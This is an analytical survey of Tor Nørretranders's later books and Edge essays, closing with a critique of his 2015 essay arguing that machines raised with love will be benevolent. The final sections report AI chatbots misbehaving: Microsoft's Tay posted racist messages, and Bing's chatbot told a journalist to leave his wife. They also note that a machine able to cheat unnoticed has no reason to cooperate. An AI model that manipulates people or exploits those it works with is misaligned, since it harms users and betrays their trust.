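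Adding this to the benefit cancels the terms in B′ and B″. Near ẑ the signaler's fitness is B(ẑ) + D − ε(z − ẑ)². If ε is positive, fitness is highest at ẑ, so nobody gains by claiming to be better than he is. D is the amount that signaling itself adds to or subtracts from an honest signaler's fitness. Changing D raises or lowers the whole curve without moving its peak, so D can be large and negative, zero or even positive.

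Nørretranders can accept this and keep most of his book, because his argument requires generosity to be a reliable sign of quality, and it can be one without being wasteful. His account does become somewhat less romantic. The Susijn Agency's *The Generous Man* summarizes his view as the need to impress a mate by "doing something difficult", but under the corrected theory, a rich man can also impress people by giving away what he won't miss.

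It is harder to establish whether generosity evolved for courtship in particular. Ferguson, Quigley and colleagues (2019), in *To help or punish in the face of unfairness*, cite earlier findings that men generally cooperate in romantic situations and that women choose men who do. But Novakova, Machová and colleagues (2021), in *Looking Like a Million Dollars*, list two older explanations beside sexual selection, namely that people help relatives who share their genes and that they help those who will help them back. A third alternative, closer to Nørretranders's own explanation, is that people may compete in generosity because others want generous partners for work, trade and defense. *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* describes an experiment by Barclay and Willer in which two players each gave up to ten dollars to a common pot, which the experimenters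 doubled and split between them. A third person then joined one of the two for another round. Players gave more when the newcomer could choose between them, although the game did not involve courtship.

The field evidence is also ambiguous. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, share food far beyond their own households, and some anthropologists think the men do so to advertise their hunting. Stibbard-Hawkes, Amir and Apicella (2023), in *A cost for signaling*, note that researchers have used the same kind of correlations both for and against this idea. Sexual selection probably explains part of human generosity, but by writing "merely" in the book, Nørretranders attributes all of it to sexual selection.

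Kristeligt Dagblad's reviewer thought that Nørretranders wanted above all to overthrow *homo economicus*, the rational and self-interested person of economic theory. In his theory, sexual advantage explains why generous feelings evolved, but a generous person need not have that advantage in mind. This would give him a good answer to anyone who objected that he keeps the self-interest and only replaces money with sex. Marie Louise Kjølbye wrote in the Danish newspaper *Information* that he had become the Jules Verne of the age and that the book was really a modern novel with a happy ending. The Susijn Agency quotes this as praise and reports Danish sales of more than 35,000 copies. A blog review, Keirality's *Sexual Selection* (2010), praised the way he applied the principle to subjects that even Zahavi might have avoided, including his prediction that computers and robots will have to learn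 generosity and, in the end, sex.

### Food, waste and the commons

From 2005 Nørretranders wrote more and more about where food and energy come from, in *Menneskeføde* ("Human Food", 2005), *vild verden* ("Wild World", 2010) and *afskaf affald* ("Abolish Waste", 2012), the last from Renosam, an association of Danish waste companies. He also found an audience among chefs. In the blog posts leading up to *Thinking about thinking machines*, he recalls speaking at each of the first three meetings of MAD (Danish for "food"), a symposium started by René Redzepi of the Copenhagen restaurant Noma. The first talk was called *From Wild to Tame and Back Again*. At the third, he had 500 chefs tickle one another and told them to tickle their guests on the inside.

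He set out his whole view most plainly in "We are waking up", an essay for the catalogue of *Tomorrow is the Question*, a 2019 exhibition at the ARoS art museum in Aarhus. In it he tells a story in three stages. For most of history, people lived well on wild food. When the last Ice Age ended about 10,000 years ago, the sea flooded the best land, and people took up farming in a panic. Since then they have believed that the world is mean and will provide nothing unless they control it, and this belief has led to pesticides, exhausted soil and a changing climate. Now they are discovering that "the world is kind." Rain falls from the sky, sun and wind carry more energy than anyone needs, and food grows by itself. He looks forward to a "high-tech Stone Age" in which people again live on what flows past them.

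He is right about energy. The sunlight reaching the ground carries several thousand times as much energy as humanity uses, and solar panels and wind turbines collect it without using anything up. The difference between living on a flow and running down a stock is the best idea in the essay. But he also warns against building dams and depots. Even if he means this mainly as a figure of speech, a country that runs on sun and wind has to store energy for dark, windless evenings.

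His history of farming is much weaker. Farming began separately in several parts of the world, some of them far from any coast, and people in the Near East took a thousand years or more to fully domesticate wild grasses, which is too slow for a panic. He could have made a better case by citing skeletons, which show that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them.

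Wild food could support only a small fraction of the people alive today. Foragers usually live at well below one person per square kilometer. About 130 million square kilometers of land are free of ice, so even one forager on every square kilometer, deserts included, would make 130 million people, less than 2 percent of the present population. About half of people today depend on crops grown with synthetic nitrogen fertilizer. Nørretranders is right that there is enough food, since farms supply nearly 3,000 kilocalories per person per day, and most of the roughly 670 million people who the UN estimates went hungry in 2024 were poor or caught in wars. But that food comes from farming, which the essay treats as the mistake.

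He foresees this problem and writes that people will be able to live on wild things once they have invented advanced methods of fermentation, collection and sorting. Fermentation may well produce a lot of protein on very little land, but a steel tank in which technicians keep one microbe at the right temperature and keep out all others is even more controlled than a wheat field.

Nørretranders also expects the world's population to reach eleven billion by the end of the century and then stop growing. This was close to the UN's central 2019 projection of 10.9 billion for 2100. The UN's 2024 revision also projects an end to growth, but with a lower peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and a slight fall after that. He presents the slowdown as only now happening, but the growth rate has been falling since the 1960s.

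The essay also bases its case for abolishing waste on a natural cycle. Plants capture sunlight, animals eat the plants, and bacteria turn the dung into plant food, so nothing is wasted. Nørretranders extends this to carbon dioxide, which he says is missing from the soil it came from. That is true of the carbon released by clearing and plowing land, but most of today's emissions come from coal, oil and gas that were deep underground, and farmland can't hold nearly that much carbon.

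*fælledskab* (2011), which he wrote with Søren Hermansen, is about how people manage what they share. Hermansen, who led the conversion of the island of Samsø to renewable energy, supplied the practical stories, and Nørretranders supplied the theory. The title joins the Danish words for a common and a community, and the English edition calls the result "commonities". The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found many fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems where the users had made their own rules to prevent overuse. Such rules address the standard worry about commons, which is that each herder gets the full profit from an extra cow but bears only part of the damage to the pasture, so the herders together ruin it. Nørretranders and Hermansen conclude that communities with such rules are a stronger force than the market or the state, and that solutions come from the outskirts and not from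 headquarters. This is a considerable change from his view in 1981, when he expected computers to bring central control of the economy.

Samsø only partly supports the conclusion. The island became Denmark's renewable energy island by winning a government competition in 1997, and guaranteed prices for wind power made it much easier for islanders to invest in turbines. The community did the work, but on terms set by the state. Ostrom's findings are also hard to reconcile with the ARoS essay's warning against gates and checkpoints. In her studies, the commons that lasted usually had clear limits on who could use them, and people who monitored the users.

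### Buildings and lamps

Nørretranders applied the idea of flows to architecture in *The Heart of the Stone*, an exhibition he curated at the Danish Architecture Centre in Copenhagen in 2014. It presented the work of the Danish firm Lundgaard & Tranberg as channels for light, energy and people, whereas most architecture shows present buildings as beautiful objects. There was running water and brickwork to touch, and a giant stereoscope with four mirrors showed the Royal Playhouse in three dimensions. He wanted visitors to go out afterwards and look at the city.

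Nørretranders's own small press published *Light!*, his book with the Danish-Icelandic artist Olafur Eliasson, on 13 December 2015. Nørretranders wrote the main text, which appears with about 70 images from Eliasson's work and passages from conversations they recorded on long walks. In the book, the two complain about low-energy bulbs and "overcast weather in the living room", presumably the even glow that removes shadows.

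The complaint about bulbs has a sound basis in physics. An object can reflect only the colors in the light that falls on it. A glowing filament gives off every visible color, while the energy-saving fluorescent tubes of the time produced a few narrow bands, so skin and food looked wrong. But a filament also turns about 95% of its electricity into heat. The book discusses how to respect both the climate and the quality of life, and presents LEDs and quantum dots (tiny crystals that emit light of a chosen color) as possible solutions. LEDs have since largely solved the problem, because good ones render colors well and use a small fraction of the power a filament bulb needs.

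### Kant, and then wisdom

*Se frem* ("Look Ahead"), which People's Press published on 30 October 2017, is the most philosophical of the later books. In the subtitle, Nørretranders promises a passage from a time of dissolution to a time of enlightenment. The Danish words for "dissolution" and "enlightenment" differ by one letter. He organizes the book around Immanuel Kant's remark about the starry sky above him and the moral law within him.

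The part on the sky is about how people know anything, and it draws on the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who holds that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. According to the Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid, Nørretranders calls these predictions drafts and says that people see only their own drafts. In one respect this improves on *Mærk verden*, where he argued in 1991 that the brain discards nearly everything it receives, without explaining much about how it selects what to discard. A brain that predicts can ignore whatever it already expected. He adds that people will begin to understand themselves when they build robots with a will and an inner world of their own.

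The part on morality is about Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that a person should act only on principles that everyone could follow. Nørretranders applies it to the environment. One family's flight makes no measurable difference to the climate, so the family can always excuse it by calculating the consequences, but they can't want everyone to reason that way. The rule gives people a reason to act, but it doesn't stop their neighbors from flying, so he still needs his commonities.

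Kant is an odd choice of support for Nørretranders, who praised inclination for 350 pages in *The Generous Man*. Kant thought that an act has moral worth only if a person does it from duty, and that a kind deed done from inclination has none. The two books are compatible if evolution made people capable of caring about principles and they then follow those principles for their own sake, but in that case the earlier "merely" is a considerable exaggeration.

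*Ny Tid*'s reviewer praised his teaching and his graphics, and ended by asking whether the new enlightenment would come in time. The Susijn Agency's *Look Ahead* quotes mostly enthusiastic Danish reviews. *Politiken*'s reviewer, a self-declared pessimist, thought the book was very good because pessimists exist.

The title of *Karma Corona* refers to the pandemic, and The Susijn Agency described the book as recent when *Det udelelige* came out again in 2022. In *Hul igennem*, whose title is a Danish expression for getting through to someone, Nørretranders argues that ordinary good sense has failed to deal with the climate and the loss of species, and that people need wisdom. For him, wisdom means seeing a thing from several sides and in its wider setting, and encountering a person or a piece of nature as an individual rather than as an example of a category. The book also covers child psychology,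 psychedelic drugs and what selfies do to the ego. BookBeat stresses in its Danish description that this wisdom is worldly and requires no higher powers.

A review in POV International, which The Susijn Agency's *Awestruck* quotes at length, highlights Nørretranders's political argument. He expects old people, who are numerous and have time and long experience of empty promises, to join the young in a rebellion to save the planet. He takes the idea that wisdom belongs to old age from the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson, but Erikson was less hopeful. He described old age as a struggle between integrity and despair, with wisdom as the reward for those who come through it well.

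## What has he contributed to Edge, and what did he say there about thinking machines?

Edge is a website on which the New York literary agent John Brockman published short essays by scientists, writers and artists, and conversations with them. It grew out of the Reality Club, whose members met in New York, and went online in 1996, according to Edge's *How Is the Internet Changing the Way You Think?* (2010), though Brockman has also given the year as 1997. From 1998 to 2018 he asked the members an Annual Question, after consulting the editors Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly and the historian George Dyson. Members answered by email, and readers could not comment. The 2014 round produced 175 essays totaling 129,000 words, or about 740 words each, according to Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014).

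Nørretranders took part from the first round to the last. Edge's site reproduced a Danish review that called him "the only Dane in the club" (*Is the Internet Changing the Way You Think*, 2013). The format suited a writer with a striking idea and little wish to defend it at length. In *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?*, Brockman (2006) quotes the critic David Honigmann, who noticed that the answers did not directly engage with each other.

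### From shared experience to the last question

In 1998 Brockman asked members which questions they were asking themselves. Nørretranders asked how much of their experience people can share with others. Edge introduced him as the author of *The User Illusion*, then about to appear in America, and his question comes from that book. If words carry few bits and listeners supply the rest from memory, a speaker can't easily share an experience unlike any the listener has had.

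A year later he named the mirror the most important invention of the past two thousand years. Before the Renaissance, he writes in *The Mirror* on Edge, people could see themselves only in lakes and polished metal. Once mirrors hung in ordinary homes, people looked at themselves from outside every day, and about the same time they adopted manners for eating and dressing. He thinks this habit produced the modern ego, and that many people now take their reflection to be more real than their view from within.

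The history fits only loosely. Wealthy Romans had good mirrors, and Erasmus published his manual of manners in 1530, long before most European households owned a glass mirror. Chimpanzees also learn to recognize themselves, so the ability is much older than mirrors. Nørretranders could answer that he means the daily habit, not the ability. He had also followed Julian Jaynes in placing the birth of the conscious I near the time of Homer, so mirrors seem to have had little part in it. But on The Jim Rutt Show, Rutt recalled a suggestion in *The User Illusion* that this kind of consciousness declined in Europe's dark ages. If so, mirrors could have helped to bring it back.

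In 2002 Brockman again asked for questions, and Nørretranders asked "Why bother?", meaning why people explore new things. He opens his answer, in *EDGE 96* (forwarded by Thomas, 2002), by remarking that many human skills let a person do something with less effort. A creature that only wanted to save effort would have no obvious reason to look for something new to do. He returned to exploration thirteen years later, when he wrote about machines.

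In 2005 Edge asked its members what they believed but could not prove. Nørretranders, an atheist, replied that he had faith in having faith. He argued that people can trust each other and life itself without a god, and that they have good grounds to do so, because each of them descends from an unbroken line of survivors going back to the amoeba and has inherited their skill at surviving. But the last dodo also descended from an unbroken line of survivors, so such ancestry is weak grounds for confidence. It shows that a creature's traits worked under past conditions, and Nørretranders's own example of nuclear weapons is a new condition. His point about trusting other people is better, since people could hardly trade or cooperate if they waited for proof that others would keep their word.

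He was less cheerful in 2006, when Brockman asked for ideas that were dangerous because they might be true. In "Social Relativity", Nørretranders proposed that once people have enough to survive, their well-being depends on how much they have compared with others. If so, growth can't make everyone happier, because not everyone can get ahead of the rest. People do care a good deal about rank, but absolute wealth seems to matter too. In 2008 the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers compared many countries and found that people in richer ones were more satisfied with their lives. They found no income level at which the effect stopped.

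Two later answers are about flows. In 2008 he wrote that he had changed his mind about his body, which he used to regard as hardware and now regarded as software. In Edge's *Permanent Reincarnation*, he writes that a chair is stable because its atoms stay put, but a body is stable in the way a river is, with 98 percent of its atoms replaced every year. The river is a good image for metabolism, but the 98 percent figure mostly reflects water and other fast-moving material. An adult renews only about a tenth of the skeleton in a year, not all of it in a few months as he says, and most nerve cells in the cortex are as old as the person.

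Edge's 2010 question was how the internet was changing the way its members think. In *Dare, Care and Share*, Nørretranders says the internet taught him to stop storing knowledge and pass it on, as plants pass oxygen to animals, and he wants people to treat energy and materials in the same way. But sharing is easy on the internet because copying costs almost nothing and someone who sends a friend an article still has it, whereas someone who gives away a loaf of bread does not.

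In 2011 he recommended "depth", the work hidden behind a simple result, as a concept that everyone should know. Two years later, in "The Loss of Lust", he worried that screening eggs, partners and embryos could destroy an inherited skill at choosing a mate. He thinks desire steers people towards partners who are fertile, healthy and compatible with their own immune systems. He adds that the wish to attract partners drives much of science and art, so culture might suffer too. But desire can't detect most of what doctors screen for. Carriers of cystic fibrosis, for example, look no different from anyone else, yet each child of two carriers has a one in four chance of the disease.

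Brockman's question for 2014 was which scientific idea should be retired, and Nørretranders chose altruism. *The 2014 Edge Question* (2014) quotes his argument that people need the concept only if they assume humans are basically selfish, whereas most actions are reciprocal and serve both sides. This view is milder than the one in *The Generous Man*, which described kindness as a way to win a mate. It also doesn't account for people who give blood to strangers.

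In 2018 Brockman asked for "the question for which you will be remembered", then ended the series. Nørretranders contributed a question. In *The Final Question*, a post about the end of the series, Nørretranders (2019) called the series a "fantastic marathon" and Brockman an "intellectual enzyme".

### "Love": what thinking machines will teach people

Edge's 2015 question was "What do you think about machines that think?" Nørretranders opens his answer, *Love*, by predicting that thinking machines will be like the Moon landings, which had the opposite effect from what everyone expected. The Apollo program led people to see their own planet from outside instead of beginning an age of space travel, and the picture of the Earth above the Moon became a symbol of ecology. He says thinking machines will likewise mainly teach people about themselves. He had used the same picture of the Earth in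 1999 as a parallel to the mirror.

The comparison is attractive but a little too neat. The famous photograph came from Apollo 8, which orbited the Moon in December 1968 without landing, so nobody had to walk on the Moon to get it. The astronauts also saw the Earth directly, whereas learning about people from a machine requires an inference. An engineer can build an aircraft without finding out how a pigeon flies. Similarly, a machine that solves a problem shows one way of solving it, and researchers still have to check whether people do it that way.

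He thinks people will learn that they "do not think the way we think". An adult who sees a child in danger acts at once and thinks about it afterwards. He made this argument about unconscious processing in *Mærk verden*, and here he adds that unconscious thought is social as well as fast. He disputes the idea of *homo economicus* by citing experiments in which people cooperate when they act without hesitation and choose to be selfish only after "thinking for some seconds".

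He does not name the experiments, but his description closely matches those in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, a 2012 paper by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak. In their game, four strangers each decide how much of a sum of money to put into a common pot. The experimenters double the pot and divide it equally, so each dollar put in earns the group two dollars but returns only fifty cents to the giver. In one of the ten studies, some players had to decide within ten seconds and others had to wait at least that long. Among those who kept to the time limits, the hurried players gave about 15 percentage points more of their money.

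In 2017 Samantha Bouwmeester, Peter Verkoeijen and colleagues reported that 21 research teams had repeated that study. Among players who kept to the time limits, the hurried ones again gave more, by 10.4 points. But about two thirds of the players under time pressure had answered too late, while only 7.5 percent of those who had to wait had answered too early. Leaving out the late players means comparing nearly everyone who had to wait with the minority who decided quickly, and these may be different kinds of people. When the teams counted every player, the hurried ones gave 0.4 points less. The same calculation on the original data had shown them giving 8.6 points more.

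| Hurried players' extra giving, in percentage points | 2012 study | 21 teams, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Only players who kept to the time limit | 15.3 | 10.4 |
| All players | 8.6 | −0.4 |

Time pressure therefore probably does not make people more generous. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues analyzed 82 experiments and found a small effect of intuition overall, but it disappeared when they left out six experiments that had told people to rely on emotion. Nørretranders could not have known this in 2015. People in these games do give far more than *homo economicus* would, but a lack of time to think does not seem to be the reason.

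He next claims that people become "cold and egoistic" when they play against computers, and that one can measure the difference in the brain and the blood. The best-known evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split ten dollars and neither gets anything if the other refuses. When Alan Sanfey and colleagues scanned 19 people playing it in 2003, the players often refused offers of one or two dollars from another person, but accepted such offers more often from a computer. The anterior insula, a brain region linked to disgust, also responded more strongly to unfair offers from people.

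This is colder play, but hardly more selfish in the ordinary sense, because a player who accepts a bad offer gives up a chance of revenge. In 2016, Celso de Melo and colleagues found something closer to his "egoistic" when people in three money games felt much less guilt about exploiting machines than about exploiting other people. But Clifford Nass and colleagues had shown in 1999 that people are polite to computers. They rated a computer's performance more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating. People evidently don't always treat machines as *homo economicus*, and they may well be kinder to a machine that talks than to one that only makes offers.

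### Why he thinks machines need a kindergarten

Nørretranders concludes from the games that evolution was wise to make people social, because unselfish people do better in the long run. Game theory can specify when this is true. Suppose two players earn 3 each per round if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while a lone cheat earns 5, and a player who has been cheated never cooperates again. If the chance of another round is always *w*, a player's expected total is 3/(1 − *w*) from cooperating and 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*) from cheating. Cooperation earns more when *w* is greater than one half. His conclusion therefore holds for partners who will probably meet again and can retaliate. It gives a machine no reason to be kind if the machine can cheat unnoticed or no longer needs its partners.

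He then asks how a capable mind grows, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec's comparison of how much information animals and machines can process and store. Nørretranders puts viruses, worms and computers at the simple end, and whales, elephants and humans at the powerful end. The powerful ones are all mammals, which are born unfinished and learn by trying things: "You bang your head into a table until you learn not to." Young mammals can learn this way because older ones feed and comfort them, and this love gives them the confidence to go out and collect "some big data about the world".

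Computers in 2015 were too powerful to be classed with worms. Moravec had estimated in 1998 that a human brain does the equivalent of about 100 trillion operations per second, and by January 2015 the fastest supercomputer, China's Tianhe-2, did more than 300 times as many. Machines were also no longer confined to following rules. In 2013 researchers at DeepMind had described a program that learned to play Atari video games by trial and error, from the picture and the score.

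The claim about love is stronger. In the 1950s the psychologist Harry Harlow put infant monkeys in a strange room. When their cloth substitute mother was there, they clung to her and then began to explore. Without her, many froze or crouched in a corner. But octopuses explore and learn well without a mother's care, since the mother dies at about the time her eggs hatch. Care is one way to make a long education possible, and it may be the only way for an animal as helpless as a human baby. A program needs an environment where mistakes do no damage, and a simulator provides that without affection. If the program loses a video game, for example, it can start again.

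Nørretranders nevertheless concludes that people will have to give machines love. He says the work will be "more like a kindergarten than a hi-tech lab". Machines must be free to do weird things and follow their own will, "not tame, but wild", a word he had also used for food. In his view, something that can reproduce and change is alive and no longer artificial, and something that thinks on its own is a creature and no longer a machine. He predicts that it will be "illogical, intuitive and benevolent", and that people will wonder why until they see that they made it in their own image.

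The weakest step in his argument is the claim that machines treated with love will be kind. By his own account, human kindness rests on instincts that evolved over a very long time, and a machine does not inherit them by being well treated. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took a young chimpanzee, Gua, into their home and raised her beside their baby son. After nine months she still spoke no words, and the boy had begun to imitate her food calls. The same care has different effects on animals that inherit different traits. If machines do take after people, they may be cruel as well as kind. Nørretranders does not say which training methods would count as love, or what happens if the care fails and the wild machine is not kind.

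### Turing's child and Hinton's mother

The idea of raising a machine is much older than the essay. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing suggested that engineers build a simple "child machine" and educate it, instead of programming an adult mind. Its teacher would use rewards and punishments, and the machine would become less likely to repeat whatever it had done just before a punishment. The teacher would also give it instructions in symbols, because rewards alone would be too slow. Turing expected the teacher to know little about what went on inside the machine. He had tried this with one such machine, but admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

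Turing's teacher wants a clever pupil and directs its conduct, while Nørretranders wants the adults to hold back. Both have people looking after machines, which works as long as people are the stronger party. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, reversed the roles, with the machine as the mother and humanity as the baby. He proposed that researchers give AI systems maternal instincts, because a mother and her baby are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

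Hinton's proposal deals with the problem that Nørretranders passes over, because it requires the machine to be kind before it becomes stronger than people. But Hinton said he did not know how to build such an instinct. And babies can influence their mothers because evolution shaped both, while nothing similar has happened with people and machines. Nørretranders could reply that being cared for early in life helps make people caring later. That is true of humans, but they already have instincts for that care to work on.

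### What has happened since

Nørretranders was largely right about learning. Developers train today's language models on huge amounts of human text, then let them try tasks and reward the attempts that succeed, rather than trying to build a mind by writing down rules of grammar or conduct one by one. This is closer to Turing's rewards than to a kindergarten, although the text gives the machine a good deal of the human image.

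Benevolence has not followed automatically. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations on Twitter. Users fed it racist remarks and it began posting racist messages itself, so Microsoft took it offline within a day. Tay was a crude program, and Nørretranders could fairly say it had a bad upbringing. But he doesn't explain in his essay how people could tell a good upbringing from a bad one before the machine starts to act.

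A more capable machine can also talk about love without being kind. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a large language model, told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Developers now put much effort into training models to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, which they would hardly need to do if kindness came with the ability to think.

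Nørretranders seems to have moved a little away from wildness. In his 2019 essay for the museum in Aarhus, he imagines "robots helping us because we ask them to". This need not contradict the earlier essay, since a friend also helps when asked, but a creature with a will of its own can refuse. He discussed consciousness at length on The Jim Rutt Show without mentioning AI, and a search found no public statement by him about language models.
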